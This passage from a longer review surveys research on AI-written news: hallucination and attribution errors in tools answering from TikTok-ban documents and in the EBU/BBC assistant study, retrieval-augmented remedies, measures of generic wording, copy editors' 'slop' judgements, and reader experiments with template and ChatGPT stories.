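Recent work relies more on automatic checking. *SUMMIR* (2026) used four language models to extract short "insights" from news articles on cricket and three other sports, then used software to score whether each article supported them. *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (2026) has a language model list the errors in a text and sort them into incorrect, not checkable, misleading and other. Under its rules, calling an actor "Indian" is an error if the data doesn't give a nationality, even if the actor is Indian. Thomson and Reiter would have accepted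 the word in that case, so error rates from the two schemes aren't comparable.

A language model is a far more capable checker than the program Thomson and Reiter tried, but its annotations still need to be validated against careful human ones. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) compares model and human annotations on texts that include soccer reports.

### Questions about 300 documents

When the source is prose, a system has to get the facts right and keep track of who said what. Hagar and colleagues tested this with 300 documents on the attempt to ban TikTok in the United States: 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and five academic papers. They used ChatGPT with GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from uploaded documents and cites passages in them.

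The researchers wrote five prompts. The broadest asked for the dominant arguments for a ban, and the narrowest asked for the arguments in one Supreme Court case, point by point and with page numbers. Each tool answered every prompt using sets of 10, 100 and 300 documents, except ChatGPT, which accepted no more than 100, for a total of 40 answers.

| Tool | Answers | Answers with a hallucination | Share | Average number in each faulty answer |
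|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 10 | 4 | 40% | 1.5 |
| Gemini | 15 | 6 | 40% | 4 |
| NotebookLM | 15 | 2 | 13% | 3 |
| All | 40 | 12 | 30% | 3 |

The paper is inconsistent about the first two rows. Its methods section lists 10 answers for ChatGPT, but its results section reports 4 of 10 for Gemini and 6 of 15 for ChatGPT. The table follows the methods section, which fits the paper's other figures. The table's counts imply 36 hallucinations in total. The researchers classed five as "alarming", the most serious grade, and reported their share as 14 percent, which matches five out of 36. The swapped counts would imply 31 hallucinations and a share of 16 percent. Both tools have a 40 percent rate either way.

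Attribution drift was one of the two main patterns. When a senator's warning about TikTok appears without attribution, a reporter can't judge whether the source is trustworthy. Softening the claim to "TikTok is seen as a threat" doesn't help, because it still leaves out who holds the view. Hagar and colleagues found hedges of this kind.

The other main pattern was that the tools described documents in ways the text did not support, such as calling an article "written for a general audience" or a legal filing "intended for legal practitioners". These remarks are plausible and often harmless. But ChatGPT also presented a possible ban as a response in kind to Chinese policy, which the document it cited did not say. In a short item about the Champaign property tax, the equivalent would be inventing a reason for the council's vote.

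These results fit the missing-information explanation better than the basketball results do, probably because news articles and court papers already state their facts in sentences that a model can repeat. With a play log, the model has to select, combine and count. This suggests that newsrooms should check the figures first when the source is a large table, and the attributions and explanations first when it is prose. Quotations need checking in both cases, since several hallucinations in the TikTok test were fabricated quotations.

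The evidence for these error types is stronger than the evidence for ranking the tools. One author coded every answer, and deciding whether a description goes beyond its source takes more judgement than checking a score. The samples are also so small that, if all three tools were equally reliable, a gap as wide as the one between NotebookLM and the other two would arise by chance about one time in seven. Even that estimate assumes the answers are independent, although they respond to the same five prompts.

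NotebookLM may well have done better because it has to cite passages. But the tools also differ in their underlying models and in how they search documents, and the experiment can't separate these causes.

### News questions put to chatbots

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) is a much larger study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC. It tested AI assistants' answers to questions about the news, not AI-written news stories. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries collected about 3,000 answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. The main percentages come from 2,709 answers to a shared set of 30 questions, such as "Is Trump starting a trade war?".

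The assistants also had to find their own sources, so some errors came from poor searching rather than poor writing. ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Pope Francis as the current pope more than a month after his death, and Copilot's answer also gave the date he died. A model given that day's press release is much less likely to make this kind of error.

The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45 percent of answers. Sourcing was the most common problem, at 31 percent, followed by major inaccuracies at 20 percent and missing context at 14 percent. Gemini raised both the overall and sourcing figures, with significant issues in 76 percent of its answers, mostly because it named sources without linking to them or linked to the wrong ones. Without Gemini, the overall figure would be about 34 percent. The rate of major inaccuracies was between 18 and 22 percent for all four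 assistants, so it is more useful than the overall figure for judging how reliably such systems report facts.

Several of the inaccuracies would be easy to miss in a short news item. ChatGPT wrote that Merseyside Police had reopened a murder investigation after a man's conviction was quashed, but the BBC article it cited said the new investigation began while his appeal was still under way. The BBC journalist who assessed the answer called the error unfair to the police because it made them appear to have waited for the court. Gemini wrote that a new law would make it illegal to buy disposable vapes, but the law banned selling and supplying them.

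Here too, some answers stated opinions as fact or credited them to the wrong source. Copilot stated as fact a Czech politician's view, given in an interview, that NATO membership provides the best security guarantees in modern history. It also presented the White House's account of how it had calculated its tariffs as settled, although several economists had disputed it. Gemini listed the Swedish broadcaster SVT among the critics of Viktor Orbán, then Hungary's prime minister, when SVT had only reported the criticism. Six percent of answers had a significant problem in separating opinion from fact.

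Altered quotations were more common. Of the 1,053 answers that contained a direct quotation, 12 percent had a significant problem with it. In an answer about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, Perplexity quoted a union leader, Sharon Graham, as objecting to "drastic pay reductions", but in the BBC article it cited, she had spoken of "savage pay cuts". Perplexity had put a paraphrase inside quotation marks, the same error that appeared in the stories by The New York Times and Ars Technica. The 12 percent rate suggests that those published errors came from an ordinary weakness of the tools rather than a rare malfunction.

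Results varied widely with the type of question. Excluding sourcing problems, 48 percent of answers about a trade war had a significant issue, compared with 9 percent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Answers about fast-moving stories and disputed claims, both common in news, had the most problems.

The study had no human comparison group, so it can't show how many problems the same journalists would have found in answers written by reporters. The share of answers with a significant issue ranged from 26 percent at one broadcaster to 67 percent at another. Language, the available sources and differences in how strictly the journalists judged may explain some of that range. The broadcasters also have a stake in the result, because they want more control over how AI companies use their work.

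The BBC had run a similar test six months earlier, and its results improved in the second round. The share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51 to 37 percent, and the share that confused opinion with fact fell from 12 to 3 percent. The share with major inaccuracies fell from 31 to 25 percent, but with samples of 362 and 237 answers, that difference could be due to chance. The first round used paid versions of some assistants, while the second used free versions, so the underlying technology may have improved more than these figures show.

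EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. It does not appear to have published a second international round since.

### Remedies

Cleaner data produced the largest measured improvement in these tests. When the facts are spread across many documents, the usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches the documents for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt.

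Lin and Tsai (2025), in *ScoreRAG*, built such a system for Chinese-language news, with an archive of 2.31 million articles from 2018 to mid-2024. A user enters a topic, and the system then works in stages:

1. It finds the stored passages closest in meaning to the topic and retrieves the full articles they come from.
2. A small language model scores each article's relevance from 0 to 100 three times. The system averages the scores and discards articles below 20.
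3. The model summarises the remaining articles, with more detail for those that scored higher.
4. A language model writes the new article from the summaries and adds reference numbers to show its sources.

The test compared ScoreRAG with a language model that wrote from the topic alone, without documents. Another language model rated all 50 articles in the test, and two professional journalists reviewed ten each. On a five-point scale that gave the most weight to accuracy and informativeness, the journalists' average was 3.83 for ScoreRAG and 3.08 for the model without documents. The rating model's averages were 4.64 and 4.34. It gave both systems higher scores than the journalists did, with a smaller gap between them, which is a further reason for caution about automatic judges.

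The result supports giving a model documents, but it doesn't show that the scoring and graded summaries help. To test those steps, Lin and Tsai would have to compare ScoreRAG with a simpler system that retrieves the same articles and passes them straight to the model. A five-point rating is also much coarser than marking every sentence. A three for accuracy means minor factual errors, and an average score doesn't show how many false claims an editor would have to find.

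ScoreRAG's "consistency score" measures how closely an old article matches the topic. The system does not compare the finished article with its references. An archive also can't supply facts about a new event. For a story about Friday's match at Riverton, the system could retrieve last season's results and write accurate background, but any final score it gave would be a guess.

Editors can use reference numbers to find sources, and Hagar and colleagues recommend a marker for the supporting passage after every claim. The editor still has to open the source, because it may not support the claim. In one example from the EBU study, ChatGPT's answer about Pope Francis cited a Wikipedia page about the Finnish broadcaster Yle.

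### Current models and missing facts

Developers have since replaced all the models in these tests. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, writes that the weaknesses of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 are "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". This is one experienced early user's impression rather than a count of errors. Researchers do not appear to have published hand-marked tests of the late-2026 models on match reports or news documents. Error rates from 2025 probably overstate how often current models get facts wrong, but by an unknown amount.

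Models may be improving more slowly at choosing the right facts. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six recent models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group. In the research tasks, the models struggled to pick out the key findings. Reporters need the same skill to write a lead, though these tasks weren't news stories.

Checking each sentence against its source can't detect omissions, because there is no sentence to check for a missing fact. ESPN's report on Alex Morgan's last match, which left out the farewell, might have earned a perfect score. To measure omissions, researchers would have to list the necessary facts before the system writes each story, then count how many the story leaves out.

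## Measurements of wording and structure

Generic phrasing is a matter of degree, so anyone comparing texts needs something to count. Here are two invented leads about roadworks in Riverton, each 30 words long. The first is vague:

> Riverton officials have announced major work on a busy local bridge, a move that is expected to affect many residents and businesses as the community looks ahead to the future.

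The second is specific:

> Riverton will close the Mill Street bridge to cars for 11 weeks from May 4, sending about 6,200 drivers a day through Lakeside, city engineer Ana Ruiz said on Tuesday.

| Count | Vague lead | Specific lead |
|---|---|---|
| Names of people and places | 1 (3 per 100 words) | 4 (13 per 100 words) |
| Figures | 0 | 3 (10 per 100 words) |
| Claims with a named source | 0 of 3 | 4 of 4 |
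| Different words | 27 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Verbs, adjectives, adverbs, prepositions and conjunctions | 13 | 9 |

The two leads differ clearly in names, figures and attribution. They barely differ in variety of vocabulary, because a 30-word sentence seldom repeats anything except words like "the". The last row is a rough version of idea density, which uses those parts of speech as a proxy for ideas. The vague lead scores higher because "major", "busy" and "local" count as ideas, while "Lakeside" and "6,200" don't.

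None of these counts measures accuracy. The specific lead would score just as well if Riverton had no engineer called Ana Ruiz, so a model can improve its score by inventing details.

Repetition becomes visible only across many stories. *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to measure it. One is to compress the text with software that replaces repeated strings, since repetitive text shrinks more. The other is to label each word with its part of speech and look for recurring sequences. "A hard-fought contest between two determined teams" and "a thrilling game between two talented sides" share few words but have the same sequence of seven labels. Earlier work by Shaib and others found that language models repeat such sequences more than people do.

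### Six models and The New York Times

*Contrasting Linguistic Patterns in Human and LLM-Generated News Text* (Muñoz-Ortiz, Gómez-Rodríguez and Vilares, 2023) compares very short news texts written by models with those from a newspaper. The final version, published in 2024, uses the opening paragraphs of New York Times articles from October 2023 to January 2024, which appeared after the models were released. Each model received an article's headline and the first three words of its opening paragraph, then continued for up to 200 tokens. The models were four sizes of Meta's LLaMA, Falcon 7B and Mistral 7B, all pretrained models without the further training that produces a chatbot.

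| Measure | New York Times | Range for the six models |
|---|---|---|
| Proper nouns, share of tokens | 9.61% | 8.75–9.52% |
| Numbers, share of tokens | 1.77% | 1.95–2.05% |
| Adjectives, share of tokens | 7.58% | 6.69–6.86% |
| Sentences of 11 to 30 tokens | 50% | 63–65% |
| Sentences of more than 40 tokens | 12% | 4–5% |
| Different words per 1,000 tokens | 491 | 424–466 |

The models used almost as many proper nouns as the journalists, slightly more numbers and fewer adjectives, so their writing was not generic in its use of names and figures. But they had no information beyond the headline, so most of the names and figures they added must have been guesses. Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues suggest that the numbers may reflect an effort to sound convincing. A simpler explanation is that the models predicted numbers because they are common in news reports.

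The models wrote more uniform sentences and used fewer different words than the journalists. Part of the vocabulary gap may come from the method. The researchers joined all the texts from one source, cut the result into segments of 1,000 tokens and counted the different words in each. The largest LLaMA model wrote about 50% more sentences than the journalists from the same headlines. Each of its segments therefore covered fewer stories, which would reduce the variety of words no matter who wrote them. That can't explain the result for Falcon, which had the lowest vocabulary score but wrote only about 10% more sentences than the journalists.

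The settings also affect word choice. The researchers used a temperature of 0.7, which favours likely words by raising the probability of each possible next word to the power of 1 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.4, and rescaling the results. Preference tuning favours likely answers in a similar way. The researchers also excluded the least likely words at each step, although a small penalty for repetition had the opposite effect. Typicality bias can't have contributed, because these models had no preference tuning.

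### Variety of grammar

Zamaraeva, Flickinger and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory*, analysed the grammar of the same texts. They used the English Resource Grammar, a set of rules that linguists have developed over decades. It can analyse about 94 percent of well-edited English and distinguishes 298 syntactic constructions, such as a relative clause or a pair of nouns joined without articles. Software uses these rules to work out the structure of each sentence and record which constructions it contains.

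The researchers measured variety with the Shannon index:

> H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of all recorded constructions that belong to type i. The index is low when a few constructions dominate and high when a writer uses them more evenly. The New York Times text scored 3.342 and the models scored between 3.221 and 3.284, a small but statistically reliable difference. If the index uses natural logarithms, as is common, the human text was as varied as one that used 28 constructions equally often, compared with 25 to 27 for the models.

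Five of the six models used a more varied mix of lexical types than the journalists did, which reverses the previous result. A lexical type is a class of words that behave the same way in a sentence. For example, "law" belongs to one type in "the law changed" and another in "a law that schools must close", where a clause completes its meaning. Zamaraeva and colleagues do not explain the reversal.

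The journalists also used a wider range of dictionary entries than any single model. In samples of 25,000 sentences, their text contained between 5,300 and 6,200 entries that a given model never used, while each model used only 2,000 to 2,700 that the journalists never used. But this compares a whole newspaper's staff with one model. The combined output of all six models had a more varied vocabulary than the journalists' text.

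The researchers also list constructions whose frequency differed noticeably. The counts are for 25,000 sentences:

| Construction | Example | Journalists | Average model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participial clause | "having tried that" | 1,736 | 1,116 |
| Nouns joined without articles | "author and commentator" | 311 | 117 |
| Sentence starting with a conjunction | "But the observation suits him." | 939 | 2,076 |
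| Added clause | "and that's a good thing" | 2,891 | 5,660 |
| Question | "How do you stay safe?" | 268 | 428 |

The journalists packed more information into phrases, while the models added more whole clauses. A phrase such as "author and commentator", for example, identifies someone in fewer words than a clause would. None of the individual differences remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, so the table is better read as a list of hypotheses to test than as findings.

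Some of the gap may also come from what the newspaper stores as an opening paragraph. The journalists' 25,000 sentences contained only 17,850 cases of a subject joined to a verb phrase, so many were not full sentences. Wording found only in the human text included "See the results", which reads more like a label on an election page than a news lead. About a quarter of the original articles were reviews, editorials, obituaries and other material outside ordinary news.

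Zamaraeva and colleagues compared the grammar of language models with that of the 12 journalists who had more than 100 sentences each. The journalists differed more from one another than from the models, and the models hardly differed from one another. The researchers describe a model as a kind of average author. A newsroom that used one model for every item could therefore lose the variety between its writers, even if no single item looked odd. However, some of that variety probably comes from subject matter, since a restaurant critic and a war correspondent would write differently whatever their personal styles.

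### Names in headlines

The six models in those studies had a headline to work from, but Babalola, Ojokoh and Boyinbode (2025), in *LLM-Generated Negative News Headlines Dataset*, asked Llama 3 to write headlines without giving it any event. They wanted artificial bad news to test software that detects negative sentiment. The model produced 510 headlines in 58 categories, and the researchers compared their wording with that of 66 current headlines from the news aggregator NewsNow.

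The 510 artificial headlines contained 13 proper nouns in total, while the 66 real ones contained 80. Proper nouns made up 0.5 percent of the words in the artificial headlines and 15.4 percent in the real ones, not counting punctuation and common words such as "the". The artificial headlines contained no numbers, while the real ones contained 15. The real sample is small and comes from a single moment, but a gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

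The prompt is a likely cause, because the researchers asked for "general negativity" that was "not specific to any group or segment of society", and a name would make a headline specific to someone. A checklist for the project also gives "Train hits transport bus, scores injured" as a sample headline to guide the model. The sample has no names or figures, so if the researchers included it in their prompts, the model may have copied the pattern.

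The choice of bad news probably mattered too. An invented headline that accuses a real mayor of fraud could be defamatory, and developers train models to avoid such statements. Babalola and colleagues similarly guess that names in made-up negative news would be unacceptable. Asking for good news under the same conditions would test that explanation. Supplying real events, with names and figures, would test whether the model leaves out such details even when it has them.

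The model also repeated itself when asked for ten headlines about government, writing only three different ones. It did the same for the "News" category.

Llama 3, which has further training, left out names when it lacked facts, whereas the pretrained models in the New York Times experiment supplied them anyway. This fits the idea that training models not to invent facts makes their text blander. But the two experiments used different prompts and different kinds of news, so they can't establish that training made the difference.

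### Names in opinion columns

The main evidence on published text comes from opinion articles. *Echoes of Automation* (Ansari, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared about 600 paragraphs, each at least eight sentences long, from outlets in the United States, Britain and Canada. They were the paragraphs that the detector GPTZero classified most confidently as human or AI. The paragraphs classified as AI had fewer named entities (in this study, people, nationalities and groups) and more modifiers, function words (such as "of" and "the") and structural elements (nouns and punctuation).

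Ansari and colleagues conclude that AI text uses adjectives and adverbs more often. But the last three categories all rose by about the same proportion, 23 or 24 percent, which suggests that the AI paragraphs were simply longer. The paper doesn't state a unit for the figures. They can't be percentages, because the three human figures add up to 209, so they are almost certainly average counts per paragraph. The right-hand columns below divide each count by the total for the three large categories, as a rough correction for length:

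| Category | Human, count | AI, count | Human, adjusted | AI, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named entities | 6.56 | 5.33 | 3.1% | 2.1% |
| Modifiers | 38.50 | 47.68 | 18.4% | 18.5% |
| Function words | 74.30 | 91.15 | 35.5% | 35.3% |
| Structural elements | 96.57 | 119.30 | 46.1% | 46.2% |

After the correction, the rise in modifiers disappears, and named entities drop by about a third for a given amount of text, compared with 19 percent in the raw counts. The correction is approximate because the total leaves out verbs and pronouns. The modifier category also includes numbers, which make a text more specific, so even a real increase wouldn't have shown that the prose was more flowery.

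The paper's claim that AI text has a richer vocabulary is also doubtful. It rests on a rise in Brunet's index from 65.65 to 75.87. The usual formula is:

> W = N^(V^−0.165)

N is the number of words and V the number of different words. A richer vocabulary lowers the index. A 250-word paragraph scores 12.3 if it contains 120 different words and 11.2 if it contains 150. It could reach 65 only if it used about five different words, so Ansari and colleagues must have calculated the index in some other way. A higher score for AI text would normally mean a poorer vocabulary, but without knowing how the scores were calculated, a reader can't tell which group had the richer vocabulary.

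How the texts were selected also limits the finding about names. A detector classifies text partly by style, so selecting its most confident classifications picks out the most typical examples of each group. If GPTZero's classification relies on a lack of names as a sign of AI, the comparison will almost inevitably show fewer names in AI text. The finding also concerns opinion columns, where a writer can argue for several sentences without naming anyone.

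### What copy editors call slop

"Slop" became a common word for poor AI text in 2024, and Shaib and colleagues tried to make it measurable. They asked 19 specialists in writing, language technology and related fields to define it, then grouped the answers into seven kinds of fault: low density (many words for little information), irrelevance, factual errors, bias, repetitive structure, poor coherence and unsuitable tone.

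Three professional copy editors then marked these faults in news articles. Some articles were by journalists, some were versions by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or o1-pro, and some were "humanized" versions made with a prompt to avoid familiar signs of AI writing. On average, the editors called 34 percent of the articles slop. That figure combines all three kinds of article, so it doesn't show how often the editors called AI text slop or whether the humanizing prompt helped.

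The editors often disagreed about whole articles. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, pairs of editors scored between 0.12 and 0.42. They agreed more about where the problems were: across news articles and a set of short answers to questions, 64 to 80 percent of the text that one editor marked overlapped with another's marks. Editors are apparently more consistent at identifying weak passages than at deciding how many of them make an article bad.

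Editors were more likely to call a news article slop if it was irrelevant, incoherent, biased, low in information density or unsuitable in tone. Factual errors did not predict this label for the news articles, though they strongly predicted it for the short answers. An editor reading an article without its sources may miss a wrong date but will notice a paragraph that adds nothing, so making a model more accurate might not change how such editors judge its prose.

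Software was poor at reproducing the editors' judgements. Given one text that the editors called slop and one that they didn't, the best set of automatic measures would rank the two correctly about 68 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. GPT-5, given the same written guide as the editors, labelled only 8 percent of texts slop. It found 12 percent of the texts the editors had called slop, so a newsroom that used it to screen out generic copy would let most of that copy through.

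### Newer models and better prompts

Larger models wrote slightly more like the journalists in the New York Times experiment. Among the four sizes of LLaMA, the biggest had the most varied grammar. It used 466 different words per 1,000 tokens, compared with 460 for the smallest, so a model about nine times larger closed only a fifth of the gap with the journalists. The choice of model mattered more than its size, since Falcon and Mistral, which were the same size as the smallest LLaMA, scored 424 and 452.

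All six models date from 2023, and no one appears to have repeated the detailed grammatical counts on the models that newsrooms used in 2026. In the basketball tests, Qwen and Llama differed in how often they added unsupported opinions, which suggests that somewhat newer models still differ in how much they pad their stories, even when given the same facts.

The vague bridge lead would still lack the closing date if the prompt banned "hard-fought" or asked for shorter sentences. A more promising prompt would supply the date, the length of the closure and the number of drivers, and tell the model to stop when it has used them. Testing this would require scoring drafts of the same story written with and without the extra facts, and checking every added name against the source.

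### Choice of angle

A story can be generic in its choice of questions and sources as well as in its wording. Spangher, Peng and colleagues (2024) studied these choices in *Do LLMs Plan Like Human Writers?*, using 250,000 press releases and 650,000 news articles that covered them. Articles that challenged a release or put it in context took more creative angles and used more sources. The researchers then compared language models' suggestions for covering releases with journalists' actual choices. The models were closer to the journalists on angles than on sources, but their suggestions for both were significantly less creative.

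Suppose Riverton issues a press release about the bridge. A model might propose a story about investment in local roads, with a quotation from the mayor, while a reporter might ask the shops on Mill Street what 11 weeks without passing cars will cost them. Both stories could contain the same number of names and figures per 100 words, so counting them wouldn't reveal the difference. The experiment tested plans rather than finished articles, and journalists could learn things by phone that the models could not.

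Ansari and colleagues looked at where AI text appears in opinion pieces that their detectors labelled AI. GPTZero gave sentences in the first 40 percent of a piece the highest probability of being AI-written and those in the last 20 percent the lowest. The researchers infer that writers use AI to get started and then write the ending themselves. Alternatively, openings may contain more background in familiar wording, which a detector could mistake for AI text. If news writers worked the same way, they would be leaving the model to write the lead, which requires most of the news judgement.

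### Formulaic stories by people

Defenders of automated news can fairly reply that people also write to formulas, such as the inverted pyramid and the usual order of a match report. Copy editors in the slop study marked faults in articles by both journalists and models. The worst phrases in the Lede AI sports reports came from a person.

Zamaraeva and colleagues provide a partial test, because they also analysed text from The Wall Street Journal and Wikipedia. The New York Times was closer to The Wall Street Journal than to Wikipedia in its mix of grammatical constructions, which suggests that newspapers share some grammatical patterns. But the models' texts were very similar to one another and differed from all three human collections. In their use of word endings, such as plurals and past tenses, most of the models were very close to The New York Times. The conventions of news writing seem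 to explain some of the similarity between stories, while the models add further uniformity. Neither newspaper's prose is a close substitute for wire copy or school match reports, which are probably more repetitive.

A formula also need not make a story generic. The Associated Press's automated story about Apple in 2015 followed a fixed pattern and still had about eight figures per 100 words. The two invented reports of the Riverton match show the same distinction, counting every mention of a team and every figure written in numerals:

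| Text | Names per 100 words | Figures per 100 words |
|---|---|---|
| Template report, 45 words | 11 | 9 |
| Language-model draft, 200 words | 6 | 2 |

The template would produce nearly the same sentences for another match with the same pattern of scoring, so it would score badly on a measure of repetition across stories. Yet its story gives the reader far more information per word than the model's draft does. The model's wording could vary from match to match even if each story contained little information.

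Ansari and colleagues found the same overlap when they checked radio and broadcast items that at least two detectors had labelled AI. Some appeared to be template weather forecasts and subscription advertisements. Their predictable wording may have been enough for the detectors to classify them as AI-written.

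## Experiments with readers

Researchers need experiments to learn whether readers mind generic stories, because counts of names and figures can show only that a story is generic. Some experiments compare people's ratings of stories by journalists and by software without naming the author. Others keep the text the same and change only the byline, which measures what people think of automation but is poor evidence about how well the software writes.

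### Early experiments

Christer Clerwall of Karlstad University in Sweden published the first such experiment in 2014. Each of 46 media and communication students read a recap of an American football game, written either by a journalist or by a program. The students couldn't tell which of the two had written their version, according to the Tow Center's *For News Consumers*. They rated the automated recap higher for credibility and lower for readability, but the differences were small.

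With so few students, chance could easily produce small differences. The recaps were in English, which wasn't the students' first language. Stalph, Thäsler-Kordonouri and Thurman (2023) also point out in *Audience reception of news articles made with various levels of automation* that the program's recap was a factual report and the journalist's was an opinion piece. Readers would probably find an opinion piece livelier and less objective whoever wrote it.

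Graefe and Bohlken (2020), in *Automated Journalism*, combined 12 later experiments with 4,473 participants. They expressed each difference as *d*, the gap between two average ratings divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual ratings vary. A positive *d* favours human writing:

| Rating | All comparisons | Same text, different byline | Different texts, no byline |
|---|---|---|---|
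| Credibility | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Quality | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| Readability | 2.8 | 1.8 | 3.8 |

The readability figures are hard to believe. A *d* of 3.8 would put the average rating for a journalist's text above more than 99.9 percent of the ratings for automated texts. The Tow Center's account of three earlier experiments, one of which is also in the meta-analysis, calls the differences in perceived quality "rather small". Graefe and Bohlken collected both standard deviations and standard errors from the original papers, and the two may have been mixed up. In a group of 100 readers the standard error is a tenth of the standard deviation, so using it by mistake would make *d* ten times too large. This is a guess, but the figures need checking before anyone relies on them.

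Graefe and Bohlken draw no conclusions from the comparisons without bylines, because the journalists' articles in those experiments may have been better. They also note that researchers often measure readability with words such as "entertaining" and "vivid". An earnings report could score badly on both and still give investors the information they need.

Most of these experiments also used very few stories. If readers prefer one reporter's account of the Riverton match to the template's, the preference may be specific to that reporter or that match. Stalph and colleagues make this criticism of a study that used two stories for each type of author. They add that some researchers cut articles to a standard length before showing them to readers, who were therefore not rating what a newspaper would have published.

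### Twelve stories in three versions

Stalph and colleagues, who work at LMU Munich, designed a much larger experiment to avoid these problems. They searched for data stories that existed in three versions and found 12 sets. Each set contained:

- a story from a template by RADAR, the British local news service;
- a version of that story that a journalist had edited before publication, for example by adding a quotation from a local spokesperson or cutting less relevant material;
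- a story that a journalist had written without automation, using the same data and angle and covering the same place.

The researchers asked the writers of the last group to confirm that they had written the articles themselves, and left out edited versions in which only the headline had changed. The stories covered subjects such as crime, sport, transport and public health.

The polling company YouGov ran the survey between January 26 and March 1, 2023. It recruited 4,734 British adults who used online news at least once a month. Each person read one article relevant to where they lived, as plain text without a byline or logo, and had to pass an attention check. A journalist's article went to 1,542 readers, a template story to 1,599 and an edited template story to 1,593. Readers gave ratings on sliders, and the researchers converted their ratings to a scale from 1 to 60.

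| Average rating | Journalist | Template | Edited template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensibility of the article | 46.07 | 42.92 | 43.86 |
| Comprehensibility of its numbers | 44.44 | 40.17 | 41.63 |
| Liking | 33.73 | 32.76 | 33.41 |

Readers found the journalists' articles easier to understand than the automated ones, and the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. They didn't like the journalists' articles significantly more. The type of article also made no significant difference to how strongly readers reacted or to whether the feeling was pleasant.

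The gaps in comprehensibility are small compared with the differences between individual readers. The ratings have a standard deviation of about 13 points, so the template stories scored 0.24 standard deviations below the journalists' articles and the edited ones scored 0.17 below. For numbers, the gaps were 0.31 and 0.21. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random reader of a journalist's article will give a higher comprehensibility rating than a random reader of a template story about 57 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no difference. How the article was made accounts for only about 1 percent of the variation in these ratings.

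The average ratings for comprehensibility are all well above the middle of the scale, so most readers evidently understood the template stories or thought they did. The survey asked people how comprehensible an article was, and someone who misread a percentage could still give a high rating.

Stalph and colleagues report no significant difference between the template stories and the edited ones. Their figures support this for overall comprehensibility but seem not to for the clarity of the numbers, where the edited stories scored 1.46 points higher. The method that reproduces the paper's other confidence intervals gives a range of about 0.3 to 2.6 points for this gap, which excludes zero, so editing may have made the numbers slightly clearer.

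Twelve stories are much better than one or two, but still a small sample of what templates produce. The confidence intervals account for the choice of readers but not the choice of stories. The published results are averages across all the topics, so they don't show whether readers had trouble with most of the template stories or with a few bad ones.

### Too many numbers

A follow-up paper by the same team, Thurman's *Too many numbers and worse word choice*, looked for the reasons in a survey of 3,135 British news consumers. Each read one of 12 articles produced with automation or one of 12 written by journalists. The automated articles came from RADAR, and journalists had edited them before publication.

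The first experiment had exactly 3,135 readers of journalists' articles and edited template stories (1,542 plus 1,593). YouGov conducted the survey for both papers, and both used 12 matched sets of stories. The follow-up is therefore almost certainly a closer analysis of the same answers. It helps explain the gap of 0.17 standard deviations but does not independently confirm it.

Readers were less satisfied with how many numbers the automated articles contained and with their use of percentages, absolute and rounded numbers, and numeric analogies. They also gave lower ratings to the word choice and to the descriptions meant to help them picture the subject. The researchers found that the problems with numbers and word choice partly explained why the articles were harder to understand.

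Readers had made similar complaints in earlier group interviews, from which the team drew its rating criteria. *Exploring audience perceptions of, and preferences for, data-driven ‘quantitative’ journalism* (Stalph, Thurman and Thäsler-Kordonouri, 2023) reports on these interviews. According to Press Gazette, some participants found "median" too abstract and "pay packet" archaic. One said that figures "just go in one ear and out the other", while another thought that data made complicated things easier to understand.

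Here are two invented sentences about the same crime figures. The first is the sort of sentence that a template can easily produce:

> Riverton recorded 162 burglaries in the year to June, up 8 percent from 150. The rate was 5.4 per 1,000 residents, compared with a county median of 4.9.

> There were about three burglaries a week in Riverton last year, slightly more than the year before.

The first sentence has far more figures per 100 words, so it would score higher on a count of specific details. Many readers would probably remember more from the second. Template authors have a reason to write the first, because the sentence must work for every place in the dataset and only the figures are certain to be local. A high density of figures shows that a story isn't padded, but it can make the story harder to follow.

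Readers rated the two groups of articles equally on the "character" of the writing and on narrative structure and flow. This is evidence against the common complaint that template stories read mechanically, at least for RADAR's stories after editing. Journalists may have improved the worst passages before readers saw them, and the follow-up didn't include the unedited versions.

The explanation also relies on ratings that the same people gave to the same article. Someone who found a story confusing for another reason might blame the numbers afterwards. A better test of Thurman's advice to use fewer numbers would be to show readers two versions of one article, one with 12 figures and the other with four.

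### Template stories reported as AI

LMU's press release on the follow-up, *AI-generated news is harder to understand* (2024), repeatedly calls the articles AI-generated. News coverage, such as Lennon's *AI News Articles Harder to Read than Human Journalism* (2024), used the same term. The release from City St George's, where Thurman is an honorary research fellow, more accurately describes the same articles as "produced with automation".

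Data journalists at RADAR wrote the templates, including the words that readers disliked and the rules for how many figures to print. By October 2024, though, most people who read "AI-generated" would have thought of ChatGPT. The study is good evidence about one template service in Britain, but it provides no evidence about language models, which might use fewer figures and plainer words, or might replace the figures with padding.

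### Language-model news without a byline

Gilardi, Di Lorenzo and colleagues (2024), in *Willingness to Read AI-Generated News Is Not Driven by Their Perceived Quality*, tested short texts by ChatGPT on 599 people in German-speaking Switzerland. They started with ten articles on Swiss politics from SRF, the country's public broadcaster. For one set of texts, ChatGPT rewrote each article with instructions to keep all the information. For another, it received only the headline and lead and wrote a short article in SRF's style. Each participant read two excerpts, cut off at 150 words, from either the originals or one of the ChatGPT sets, and rated them before learning how they were produced.

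| Average rating out of 5 | SRF journalist | ChatGPT rewrite | ChatGPT from headline and lead |
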